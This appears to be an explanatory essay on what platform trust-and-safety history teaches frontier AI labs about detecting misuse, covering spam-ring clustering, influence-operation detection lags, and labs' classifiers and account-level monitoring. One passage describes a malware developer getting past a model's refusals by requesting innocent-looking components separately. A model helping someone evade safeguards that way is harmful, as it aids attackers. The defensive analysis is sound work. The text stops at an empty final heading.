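# What platform trust and safety history teaches about monitoring the use of frontier AI models

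## What do a platform's abuse team and an AI lab each see?

Trust and safety is the usual name for the work of finding and stopping abuse of an online service by its users, and for the teams that do it. The field developed over about twenty years at social media companies and other large sites, which had to deal with spam, stolen accounts, organised harassment and influence operations (coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate, usually by people who hide who they are). Frontier labs, the companies that develop and serve the most capable AI models, now employ similar teams. People use the labs' models to write scam messages, debug malware and draft propaganda, either in a chat window or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model.

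Sometimes a lab and a platform face the same offenders. A group that runs fake accounts on X may first draft its posts with ChatGPT, so each company holds part of the evidence. The labs have also adopted much of the way platforms work. But labs and platforms can observe different things, so a method that relies on complaints from victims, or on who befriends whom, won't necessarily work for a lab, even against the same offender.

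### From a signal to a ban

A signal is any observable fact that suggests abuse is more likely, such as a hundred new accounts behind one IP address. A single signal proves little, since a hundred students in a dormitory can also share one address. Teams therefore feed many signals into a classifier, a model that scores how likely content or behaviour is to break a rule, and tie their response to the score.

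*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes software that checked every read and write action on Facebook, 25 billion a day. One sample rule moved a message to the recipient's spam folder if it contained a link, one classifier scored the sender above 0.41 for being a fake account, and another scored the link above 0.74 for being malicious. Other rules blocked an action, demanded proof of identity or disabled the account. Analysts wrote the rules and could change them while the system ran. They could also suppress the response for a small group of affected users and see, for instance, whether people rejected the friend requests that the classifier had labelled unwanted.

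Much abuse comes in campaigns, in which one actor or group spreads the abuse over several accounts or sessions. Attackers on Facebook opened fake accounts in parallel to get round the limits on each one, so the system also counted across accounts. Simple counts, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds, but more complex calculations, such as how many different people had posted a link, took up to a day.

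Software handles the volume, and people take the cases that need judgement. They also have to work out who is at fault, because the remedy depends on it. Facebook returned hijacked accounts to their owners, deleted fake ones, and taught real people who pestered strangers with friend requests how to use the product.

### How a lab arranges the work

Anthropic's arrangement is probably the best documented of any lab's. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, engineering and threat intelligence. Policy staff decide what users may not do with Claude, the company's model, and ask outside experts in subjects such as terrorism and child safety to test those rules with difficult prompts. Classifiers, which are themselves versions of Claude, then monitor live traffic. Several can run at once, each checking for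 one kind of harm.

When a classifier flags possible misuse, the lab can warn the user or close the account, much as a platform would. It can also add to Claude's existing instructions to change its reply to a suspected spammer, or block the reply altogether. This means a lab can sometimes prevent harmful text from being written, while a platform can hide a harmful post after someone has written it.

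Slower analysis runs behind the live checks. In what Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, software summarises each interaction, then examines an account's summaries together for signs of misuse. Several hundred requests for political comments, each in a different invented voice, look like an influence operation, even though a single request for one in the voice of a retired teacher would be unremarkable. A separate tool groups conversations by broad topic so staff can follow what people use the model for without reading individual chats.

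Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated statement, describes human reviewers who take edge cases from a queue and audit the classifiers. The threat intelligence team handles the serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the team gets its leads from detection tools, enforcement colleagues, intelligence partners and public sources. Its investigators establish what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the actor is. They ban the accounts, pass what they learned to the people who maintain the classifiers, and sometimes inform governments or other companies. OpenAI has a comparable team of analysts, investigators and security engineers.

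The two kinds of human work differ greatly in scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The bans cover all kinds of violations, including use from countries where Anthropic offers no service, so the total is a poor measure of how many organised campaigns there were. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas of harm. Anthropic states that it chose them because they were notable and novel rather than typical. Nearly everything the public knows about how labs catch abuse comes from case studies selected in this way.

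### The adversarial cycle

Spammers and propagandists do not want anyone to learn their patterns and change them once a defence starts to work. Stein and colleagues described this as a four-phase loop called the adversarial cycle.

| Phase | What is happening | Who controls it | What the defender tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The abuse is running and the defender has not noticed | Attacker | Shorten it, with user reports and better detection of unusual activity |
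| Detect | The defender has noticed but is still putting a response together | Attacker | Shorten it, with tools that build and deploy new rules and models quickly |
| Defense | The response works and the attacker has not yet realised | Defender | Lengthen it, by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has realised and is looking for a way round | Defender | Lengthen it, by relying on features that are expensive to change |

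The attacker controls the phase called Detect because knowing about an attack does not slow it down. Until a response is in place, messages keep going out at whatever rate the attacker's resources and the site's general limits allow.

All four entries in the last column are meant to make the attack unprofitable. An attacker earns during Attack and Detect, wastes effort during Defense, and has to invest again during Mutate before earning anything more. If the defender shortens the first two phases and lengthens the last two, at some point the attack is no longer worth running. Facebook lengthened Defense by letting suspected phishers keep seeing their own messages while hiding them from the intended victims. To lengthen Mutate, its engineers looked for whatever would cost the attacker most to replace. Phishers who had sent messages with predictable subject lines got past text filters easily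 by inserting punctuation, HTML tags and images. When Facebook turned to user reports and IP addresses, the phishers needed botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and proxies around the world to continue.

The cycle gives two measurements. Detection lag is the time from the start of abuse to its first detection, which is the length of the Attack phase. Response lag is the time from detection to effective action, which corresponds to the phase confusingly called Detect. In one phishing attack that Stein and colleagues plotted hour by hour, the attacker began with a few accounts and took over more as people gave up their passwords. The attack was growing exponentially within a couple of hours and was detected in hour 8. The response lag is harder to state as a single number, because a first countermeasure went in immediately and engineers then improved it while they returned accounts to their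 owners.

The Facebook engineers put speed ahead of accuracy because attacks can grow this way. They preferred a 2% false-positive rate today, on an attack that affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack affects 100,000. This reasoning depends on viral spread, so it may not hold for a lab. Someone who uses a model to polish phishing emails does not take over other customers' accounts by doing so. A lab still has reason to hurry, since a single successful intrusion can do great damage, but the harm need not multiply by the hour, so the lab may be able to take more care before it bans anyone.

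### Before publication and after

Facebook's two advantages over its attackers, according to its engineers, were user feedback and knowledge of what is normal across the whole site. Feedback could be explicit, such as marking a message as spam, or implicit, such as turning down a friend request. It mattered most where technical signals failed. Malware on a victim's own computer posts from the victim's usual IP address, so the address doesn't reveal the attack. The most effective countermeasure Facebook found was to use feedback from the friends who received the junk. A platform can also see the published post, its audience, and the social graph (the links between accounts).

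Like a platform's abuse team, an AI lab knows what normal use looks like, but it lacks most of the other information that team has. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, notes that social media connects users to one another, whereas a chatbot is itself the other party to the conversation. The lab therefore has no recipient to alert it to abuse. Someone who asks a chatbot for a phishing email has no reason to report it, and the email's target may never have dealt with the lab.

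The lab does, however, see abuse earlier. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that most of the abuse its staff had found took place after the actors had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they released finished posts or malware. Anthropic made the same point about influence operations in September 2026, in a statement quoted by the broadcaster WDBO: "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built." There is also at least one clear case involving surveillance software. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and did so before the platform went into operation.

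An AI lab may also see an operation's plans, which a platform's investigators have to infer from how accounts behave. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably staff at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, who had ChatGPT edit their work reports. One report, which dealt only with Facebook, discussed how to build believable everyday personas, keep backup accounts and separate the activity of different accounts so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

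Once text leaves the model, the lab sees little of what happens to it. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the main evidence about a romance scam run from Cambodia is what the scammers typed. Their inputs suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. The same publication describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

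Another weakness of the early view is that many requests look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls these requests the gray zone, and they include translating a text, modifying code and building a website. OpenAI's models refused one Russian-speaking malware developer when the purpose was plain, and the developer instead asked for components with legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI responds by looking for patterns of behaviour across many interactions, so the lab is again trying to find campaigns.

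Even when an operation uses an AI model at an early stage, the lab may not detect it early. OpenAI's 2024 report includes two hacking groups, SweetSpecter and CyberAv3ngers, that its staff found after outside tips. In another case, Microsoft published web domains that it attributed to an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI searched for related activity, found the ChatGPT accounts, and traced their output to posts on X and Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian campaign it had disrupted in 2021. Nobody had publicly connected the two operations before, and doing so took evidence from all three companies.

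### Chat accounts, API customers and their users

How much a lab sees also depends on the kind of customer. A chat user is normally a person typing, and the lab has both the account and the conversation. An API customer is typically a business whose software sends the requests, perhaps on behalf of thousands of its own users. The business may know who those users are, but they have no account with the lab, which sees all their requests under the business's account.

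The Cambodian romance scam shows how different these roles can be. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between supervisors and workers, and do daily bookkeeping. One of them gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. The API was used to automate conversations with young Indonesian men, so its end users were the scam's victims.

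Business customers may also forbid the lab from keeping anything. A platform has to store a post in order to show it to people, but a lab can answer a request and discard it, and many companies in regulated industries insist on that. Under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention terms, existing safety systems check each interaction separately, so they can miss a campaign spread over many requests that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a remedy in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, using storage that the customer controls or holds the keys to. OpenAI staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

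Anthropic, however, had required 30 days of data retention from its Fable 5 model onward, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies. In September, after customers objected, the company announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The data can stay in the customer's own cloud, and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of it and sends flags straight to the customer, with no review by Anthropic employees required. In effect the customer's security team becomes the investigator, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the team now has an alert queue to staff. This seems well suited to catching stolen credentials or a rogue employee, but it would be a poor check on a customer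 who was involved in the abuse.

### Who wants the labs to learn from social media

Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for Stanford's trust and safety course, says that trust and safety teams have decades of operational experience with problems that AI safety researchers are only now discovering. Vykhrest (2025), who worked in TikTok's safety teams, recalls in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that platforms had no formal way to share threat intelligence until they set up a joint body against terrorist content, after years of Islamic State material. Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, compare Meta's roughly 80 pages of rules for social media with about three for its AI in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*.

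The same writers supply most of the caveats. Carozza and Nossel note that social media moderation mainly concerns what users may post, whereas disputes over chatbots concern what the company's own product tells the user. They add that the American law shielding platforms from liability for users' posts will probably not protect AI companies. Vykhrest stresses that AI systems act as well as publish, and that the company that develops a model is often not the one that deploys it. Appel considers the differences mostly a matter of degree where regulation is concerned.

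That may be right about regulation, the subject of most of this debate, but small differences matter more for detection. Facebook could waste a phisher's time by quietly withholding messages, because the phisher had no easy way to check whether they had arrived. But someone who asks a model for malware sees the answer on the screen and can test it within minutes.

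## How did platforms catch spam rings, and how fast?

The simplest spam filter judges each message by its wording and links, both of which spammers can easily change. Stein (2011), in *Protecting the Graph*, a talk at a security workshop, said that web domains are cheap for phishers and text is even cheaper. *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) examined 37 million links that spam accounts had posted on Twitter over seven months and found that 89% appeared in only one tweet. Blacklists of known harmful sites contained 8% of the links from suspended accounts.

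Spammers have a harder time hiding that several hundred accounts are working on the same job. Facebook's engineers noticed that accounts selling fake likes tended to like the same pages at about the same time, and built CopyCatch to find them. CopyCatch was designed for actions an account can perform only once, such as liking a page, rather than repeatable ones such as logging in or uploading a photo. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a more general system, SynchroTrap, which Facebook ran on its own site and on Instagram.

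In one example, a group of 450 accounts uploaded photos advertising diet pills. Over a week, the accounts posted in bursts and switched together among a small set of IP addresses. Uploads from 450 ordinary accounts were spread across the week and came from far more addresses. Someone who looked at only one of the diet-pill accounts might have thought it belonged to a person with an unusual interest in diet pills.

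### How SynchroTrap groups accounts

SynchroTrap analyzes each kind of activity separately, because accounts that upload spam photos together may do nothing else together. It reduces each action to the user, the time and a constraint, which is something the attacker cannot easily vary. For logins and photo uploads, Facebook used the IP address as the constraint, since an attacker has a limited number of machines. For likes, follows and app installations, it used the page, account or app that the spammer was promoting.

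Two actions by different users match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. Timing helps separate a spam ring from students in a dormitory, who are unlikely to upload photos during the same hours all week. Facebook kept its actual settings confidential.

The next step is to score each pair of accounts by how much of their activity matches. The score is the Jaccard similarity, a standard measure of the overlap between two sets. If A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions by the two accounts over, say, a week, then:

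Similarity = |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂| = matched actions / (actions of account 1 + actions of account 2 − matched actions)

Suppose two accounts each upload 10 photos from one IP address, and 8 of each account's uploads match the other's. Counting each matched pair once leaves 20 − 8 = 12 uploads, so the score is 8/12, or 0.67. With only 2 matches, the score would be 2/18, or 0.11. A score of 1 would mean that every action by either account matched one by the other.

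For actions that an account can repeat, SynchroTrap can calculate this score on a single constraint, such as one IP address. But an account installs a given app only once, so the score for that app can only be 0 or 1. For actions like this, the system adds up the matches and the actions across all the apps before dividing.

Finally, SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose score exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a cluster. This is a form of single-linkage clustering, in which one strong link is enough to add an account to a group. If account A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three end up in the same cluster even if A and C were never active in the same hour. This helps catch an operator who runs accounts in overlapping shifts, but it can also group accounts that have little in common. Facebook's security team discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts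 because it had found that almost all the accounts in larger clusters were malicious.

### What it caught, and how an attacker could escape

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security specialists inspected random samples of the flagged accounts to measure precision, the share that were actually abusive.

| Activity | What the accounts had in common | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision | Accounts that other systems had missed |
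|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook page likes | The page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 555,000 |
| Instagram follows | The account they followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 523,000 |
| Facebook logins | IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 552,000 |
| Facebook app installations | The app | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No earlier system to compare |
| Facebook photo uploads | IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No earlier system to compare |

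The last column is probably the most important. In every activity where a comparison was possible, Facebook's existing systems, which monitored accounts for abrupt changes in behaviour, had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap caught. However, high precision doesn't measure how many rings SynchroTrap missed, and the 200-account minimum excluded small ones by design.

Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Among the sampled accounts that installed rogue apps, 29% were fakes. Attackers had taken over another 43% with malware and 21% by tricking their owners. Instead of simply deleting the accounts, Facebook therefore required whoever was using each one to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated software). It cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the cluster, to preserve the owner's genuine likes. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts turned up in a second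 SynchroTrap cluster, because either the owner or the attacker had passed the test.

Cao and colleagues suggest that costs and deadlines keep spammers from spreading their activity out. Machines cost money, and a hijacked computer may go offline or lose its infection at any time, so an operator tends to run many accounts from the same few machines while they are available. Customers also set deadlines, and a typical job on the freelance market asked for a certain number of likes within a certain number of days. An operator who staggers the accounts to avoid SynchroTrap has to rent more addresses or deliver late.

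Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how many accounts can use one constraint, such as an IP address, undetected, but the limit is far too loose to be useful in practice. The proof requires only that no account's active hours all fall within those of another. With one-hour windows over a week, the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts per IP address. The protection comes from the attacker's costs, and an attacker with plenty of money and no deadline would have much less reason to make accounts act in step. Very short bursts can also escape if each account does too little to produce a meaningful score, and Facebook left those to its older systems.

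### Reports, rejections and neighbours

Feedback from the people who received spam helped Facebook most against malware. The site looked for accounts that sent many messages a classifier had flagged as suspicious, where many friends had also marked those messages as spam. Stein and colleagues explain that because attackers can file false reports, Facebook considered each reporter's reputation and limited the rate of reports.

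People also differ in how well they recognise fake accounts. *Social Turing Tests*, a study that used known fake accounts from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren, found that experts were consistently close to the best possible result, while paid crowd workers varied widely in accuracy. The accuracy of reports from ordinary users presumably varies at least as much.

New accounts are particularly hard to judge because they have few connections and little history. Many fake accounts begin by sending friend requests, so *Friend or Faux* (2020) proposes an algorithm that examines whom a new account approaches and how those people respond. A request is stronger evidence that the account is fake if other fake accounts approach its target more often than real users do. The algorithm can therefore use even a rejected request, long before the account has enough friends to analyse.

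Facebook made much more use of information about the people and things around an account. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for catching abusive accounts that had passed the site's earlier checks. An attacker can decide how many friend requests a fake account sends, but not how many its friends send. The system therefore calculates more than 20,000 "deep features" per account from its friends, their friends, its groups, its devices and the other accounts registered from its IP address. To limit computation, it samples up to 50 neighbours for each feature.

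The engineers left out all of the account's own characteristics. In an earlier experiment, a spam model relied on whether an account posted links. It flagged almost everyone who did, and a spammer who worked this out could have put the web address in a photo instead.

Training the system required far more examples than people could label. Facebook's specialists had labeled only 240,000 accounts by hand, so the engineers first trained a neural network on more than 30 million rougher labels, which came from user reports, simple rules and the traces of earlier attacks. In a sample that was checked, 90% to 95% of these labels were correct. The network learned to condense the 20,000 features into 32 numbers, and a second model, trained on those numbers and the specialists' labels, produced the final scores. User reports that were too unreliable to justify a ban could therefore still help train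 the classifier.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on accounts that had passed the first rounds of screening. With the threshold set for 95% precision, meaning that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive, the system found half of the abusive accounts in the test. A version without the second model found 22%. A conventional classifier, which used each account's own behaviour, could not reach 95% precision at any threshold.

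In a month of live use, the system's precision never fell below 97%. Specialists labelled a random sample of 20,000 accounts every day to estimate prevalence, the share of all accounts that were abusive. Prevalence averaged 3.8%. It would have been 5.2% if the system had not caught accounts that nothing else caught, so the system reduced prevalence by 27%. These estimates are better evidence than a count of bans because a random sample includes abuse that every detector missed.

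Before Deep Entity Classification, Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detection systems within hours. After its launch, there were no reports of attackers adapting, and its performance held steady over the month it was measured. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of manipulating so many neighbours at once. That seems likely, although one month is a short time to test resistance to patient attackers.

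### How long detection took

SynchroTrap was accurate but slow. Its daily comparisons took a few hours and its weekly aggregation took about 15 hours, so a ring could operate for days before SynchroTrap detected it. This delay was tolerable for fake likes and follows because Facebook could cancel them afterwards, leaving the ring's customers with nothing. Facebook could also extract the rogue apps, IP addresses and browser cookies a ring had used and give them to faster classifiers, which could stop the next attack almost immediately.

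Phishing left much less time, because a password theft can't be undone. Stein and colleagues chose the attack that Facebook detected in hour 8 as an illustration, so it may not have been typical. Chain letters, which real users pass on, spread even faster, reaching 1% to 5% of all communication on Facebook within minutes. Facebook routed clicks on outside links through its own servers, so that even if it recognised a link as malicious only after people had posted it, it could still warn or stop those who clicked.

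*Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* covers 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months. Of the spam accounts it identified, Twitter suspended 77% within a day of their first tweet. The median spam account had sent 13 tweets and had two followers.

The 77% figure makes Twitter look faster than it was, because it leaves out every spam account that Twitter never caught. Thomas and colleagues estimated that 6% of the accounts still active belonged to spammers, and that Twitter had caught only 37% of all spam accounts. By those estimates, Twitter stopped about 28% of spam accounts within a day (77% of 37%). Any lag calculated from suspended accounts alone has this bias. Worse detection can even make the lag look shorter, since a platform that caught only the most obvious spammers might catch all of them within minutes.

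Suspending an account did not end the campaign either. Five of the largest campaigns used a total of 145,000 accounts. One, which earned commissions by sending people to products on the Clickbank marketplace, used 16,000 accounts and lasted the full seven months. Its operators could lose accounts every day and keep going because new ones were easy to create or buy. A platform that measures how quickly it suspends each account may therefore report a lag of one day even when it has failed to stop the campaign for half a year.

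*Badly Evolved*, Alfifi and Caverlee's study of Arabic-language Twitter in 2015, appears to show much slower enforcement. They had access to all 9.3 billion Arabic tweets from that year and found that Twitter suspended only 50% of the eventually suspended accounts after their first tweet. They contrast this with the 77% from 2011, but the 2015 figure counts tweets, while the 2011 figure counts time. An account that sent 500 tweets in an hour before Twitter suspended it would count as quick by the 2011 measure and slow by the 2015 one.

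They also report that Twitter suspended 90% of these accounts within 40 days of their creation. This is an upper limit on the detection lag, because an account may lie unused for weeks before it does anything wrong. Alfifi and Caverlee identified 17,909 longer-lived accounts that were created that year, tweeted in at least six different months and were eventually suspended. These accounts made up about 0.3% of the suspended accounts and sent about 2% of that group's tweets.

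The evidence is mixed on whether these long-lived accounts behaved well for months and then changed. They repeated themselves more towards the end, but their topics changed little, and their language resembled that of short-lived spammers from the start. Alfifi and Caverlee conclude that Twitter could have detected most of them early.

In *Consequences of Connectivity*, Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014) searched 8.7 billion tweets from January to October 2013 and identified nearly 14 million victims of account hijacking. They grouped tweets that had the same link or almost the same text, ignoring digits and punctuation because spammers filled in one template with different sums of money. They then waited at least a month and checked the tweets and accounts again. Accounts that remained after the tweets were gone had probably belonged to real people who cleaned up after an attack, while accounts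 that Twitter had suspended were probably fakes.

Hijacking spread fairly slowly from friend to friend because each victim had to fall for a message. Only 30% of victims sent their first spam tweet on the first day of an outbreak, and the median outbreak lasted nine days. Thomas and colleagues calculate that Twitter would have spared the other 70% if it had stopped every outbreak within 24 hours. The 30% figure measures how fast the attacks spread rather than how fast Twitter detected them, but it shows that a defender who takes a full day to respond could still protect most of the people who would otherwise be hijacked.

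Thomas and colleagues suggest detecting outbreaks of hijacked accounts by watching for many people deleting similar tweets at about the same time. When victims or Twitter deleted a hijacker's tweet, they typically did so within an hour, but each deletion protected only that account's followers, and the outbreak continued elsewhere for days. The study also relies on such clean-up, so it would have missed attacks that neither Twitter nor the victims noticed. It excluded groups of fewer than 2,000 users as well.

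By 2018 Twitter had evidence of faster enforcement, at least against abusive apps, which are outside programs that post through its API. Security Affairs' *Twitter shared details about its strategy for fighting spam and bots* reports that Twitter suspended more than 142,000 apps in the first quarter of that year, most within a week or even hours of registration. Twitter also looked for synchronised activity across accounts, much as Facebook did.

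Outside researchers found a longer lag. *Measurement and Early Detection of Third-Party Application Abuse on Twitter* (Farooqi and Shafiq, 2019) studied abuse through the same API and, according to a Wired article that NewsLab quotes, identified more than 167,000 abusive apps in 16 months of data. More than 60% of the time, Twitter let an app send over 100 tweets before it acted, whereas the researchers' method flagged the great majority after only a handful. For about 40% of the apps they checked, Twitter seemed to take over a month longer than their method did. Twitter's figures and the researchers' may both be accurate, because Twitter measured from registration and counted only what it had suspended in one quarter, while the researchers compared Twitter with a second detector.

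### Spam detection with language models

Platforms have since added large language models to these older tools. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google staff, explains that big platforms often find it too slow and expensive to run a large model on every post. Smaller classifiers still handle most posts, and platforms send harder cases, such as sarcasm or a complicated harassment complaint, to the large model.

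A language model may save more time before detection begins. When a new kind of abuse appears, a platform has no labelled examples to train a classifier on, and human moderators may need weeks to produce them. A model can label existing posts or write artificial examples instead. In one experiment that Kath and colleagues describe, three models voted on labels for 48,330 texts, and classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as classifiers trained on experts' labels. The labels were for media bias, though, and abuse may be harder to label. Depending on their training, some models label too little as abusive and others too much, and a classifier trained on their labels could learn the same errors.

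The same technology helps spammers write a different, personalised message for every recipient. That weakens any method that looks for near-identical text, including the one that exposed the hijacked Twitter accounts in 2013. SynchroTrap should be less affected, because it doesn't use the text of messages. Even if every message is different, a spam ring's accounts still have to like the same page before the customer's deadline.

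## How did platforms find influence operations, and how late?

Most spam rings on Facebook and Twitter were selling something, and they had to act in bulk to make money. An influence operation can work with a few dozen accounts if real people trust them, and its operators can spend years building that trust.

The best-documented example is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online before and after the 2016 US presidential election. The businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded and directed it. The fullest public account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. Its volume on social media came out in October 2019 and draws on data the platforms handed over.

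### The Internet Research Agency's head start

The IRA or a predecessor was posting on Twitter in Russian by 2009 and began posting in English in 2013. By April 2014 it had a department that worked only on the United States. Its first known posts on Facebook and Instagram date from January 2015.

Journalists found out about the Internet Research Agency (IRA) early. In June 2014 BuzzFeed reported on leaked documents in which the IRA instructed each employee to run six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts. A year later The New York Times Magazine described an office of about 400 people who worked 12-hour shifts and had daily quotas of posts and comments.

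Facebook gave its first specific public warning on 6 September 2017. Stamos (2017), then the company's chief security officer, announced that a review of ad purchases had found about 470 fake accounts and Pages, probably run from Russia. They had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 ads between June 2015 and May 2017. He did not name the IRA, though Facebook later did.

The announcement came 32 months after the first known posts on Facebook and 27 months after the magazine article. The 32-month lag is uncertain at both ends, because Facebook must have found the accounts somewhat before it announced them, and the leaked documents suggest that the IRA was already using Facebook in mid-2014, before the earliest posts in the Senate's data.

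The ads were also a small part of the operation. As investigators kept looking at the same accounts, they found far more unpaid material, including about 61,500 Facebook posts and 116,000 Instagram posts. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans came into contact with the IRA's content on its main site.

Twitter followed Facebook's lead, suspending 201 accounts tied to the sources that had bought the Facebook ads, according to The Guardian's *Democrats rebuke Twitter for 'frankly inadequate' response to Russian meddling* (2017). But Media Matters' *Twitter misled Congress about the amount of Russian propaganda on its platform* quotes Twitter's lawyer, Sean Edgett, telling senators that the company had already seen IRA activity and removed accounts on a large scale in 2015.

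If so, Twitter's detection lag for the English-language operation was about two years, and its response lag was about two more. IRA activity on Twitter rose by 52% after Election Day in 2016, so the 2015 removals must have left much of the network working. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Facebook took down an IRA page called Black Matters US in 2016, and the IRA opened a replacement called BM.

### Why the spam tools missed it

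The tools that caught spam rings looked for many accounts doing the same thing at the same time. IRA employees wrote their posts by hand, and managers penalised anyone they caught copying old ones. When employees arrived at work, they switched on a proxy service that hid their IP addresses. They posted in shifts that matched American time zones and worked from a list of American holidays.

Most of what they wrote was also harmless. The IRA's Army of Jesus page on Facebook, which had more than 216,000 followers, posted little besides short religious messages in late October 2016. On 1 November it claimed that Hillary Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to religious messages. Only about 7% of the IRA's Facebook posts mentioned Clinton or Donald Trump by name. A classifier that scored posts one at a time would have flagged few of them,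 and the political posts resembled what real partisans were writing.

Complaints from recipients had been one of Facebook's best defences against spam, but many of the people who received the IRA's posts enjoyed them. Its Facebook pages had an estimated 3.3 million followers, who shared the posts 30.4 million times. Facebook admitted that its recommendation system had sometimes suggested IRA content to people who followed similar pages. Software that treats engagement as a sign of quality would have rated the pages highly.

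An IRA account called @TEN_GOP posed as the Tennessee Republican Party, and the real party asked Twitter three times to take it down. By the time Twitter did so, in August 2017, the fake account had over 150,000 followers and the real one had 13,400. Miley, a former Twitter employee, told BNN Bloomberg that anyone who wanted to remove accounts had to go through the growth team, which cared more about user numbers than about fakes. This is one person's recollection, but it would help explain why even the impersonated party's complaints achieved so little.

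The IRA also left technical clues. It paid for almost all its Facebook ads in Russian rubles, and InterAksyon's *In unprecedented hearing, Facebook berated for not catching Russian-funded 2016 political ads* (2017) reports that senators demanded to know why nobody had noticed. John Kelly, an analyst who advised the Senate committee, found one computer registering and running both left-wing and right-wing American personas on Twitter. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, noticed that the IRA would tweet from its left-wing accounts for an hour and then switch to the right-wing ones.

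Each clue is weaker than it looks in hindsight. Many legitimate advertisers pay in rubles. When Facebook searched for ads with even a faint Russian connection, such as an American IP address combined with Russian language settings, it found about 2,200 possibly political ads that did not necessarily break any rule. A ruble payment becomes suspicious when the buyer claims to be a Texan patriot and the ad is about US immigration. Catching that requires comparing payment records with the persona, which a spam team had little reason to do.

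### Propaganda through a spammer's accounts

Other propagandists have bought accounts from the same sellers that supply spammers. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* (Thomas, Grier and Paxson, 2012) examines an attack on Twitter in December 2011, when Russians were arguing over the results of their parliamentary election. Over two days, 25,860 fake accounts posted 440,793 tweets under 20 hashtags that real people were using to discuss the vote and the protests. Much of the text was gibberish mixed with political jeers, apparently meant to bury the conversation.

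Nearly all of the accounts (99.5%) had email addresses from the Russian provider mail.ru, and they were registered in bursts under names that followed four patterns. Thomas and colleagues turned those patterns into simple text-matching rules, which caught 1,657 accounts that Twitter's own algorithm had missed. They then ran the rules on a year of mail.ru registrations and found about 975,000 matches. In a hand-checked sample of 150, 4% were false positives. About 80% of the matching accounts had no friends, followers or tweets, so they were probably a seller's unsold stock.

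Login records also distinguished the bots from real users. Only 1% of the bots' logins came from Russia, compared with 56% for the real users in the same conversations. IP blacklists were less helpful, because they contained 39% of the bots' addresses but also 21% of the real users' addresses.

These signals made the network easy to map afterwards, but they did not lead Twitter to stop it early. In May 2011, 4,215 of the accounts posted their first coordinated messages, which mocked an anti-corruption blogger, and all of them could still tweet in December. They had no real followers in May, so their messages bothered nobody. After the network flooded a busy conversation, Twitter caught most of the accounts, and it had suspended 24,203 of the 25,860 by the time Thomas and colleagues did their analysis in early 2012. Twitter's default search, which ranked tweets by relevance, had limited the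 damage by returning 53% fewer of the bots' tweets than its chronological search.

*Five Incidents, One Theme*, by Verkamp and Gupta, examines five cases from 2011 and 2012 in which other political spammers used similar methods. Cruder automation was still in use in 2016, alongside the IRA's handmade personas. Twitter told the Senate committee that it had identified 50,258 automated, Russian-linked accounts that tweeted about the US election. They made up 0.016% of all its accounts and sent about 1% of the election tweets.

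### A rule about conduct

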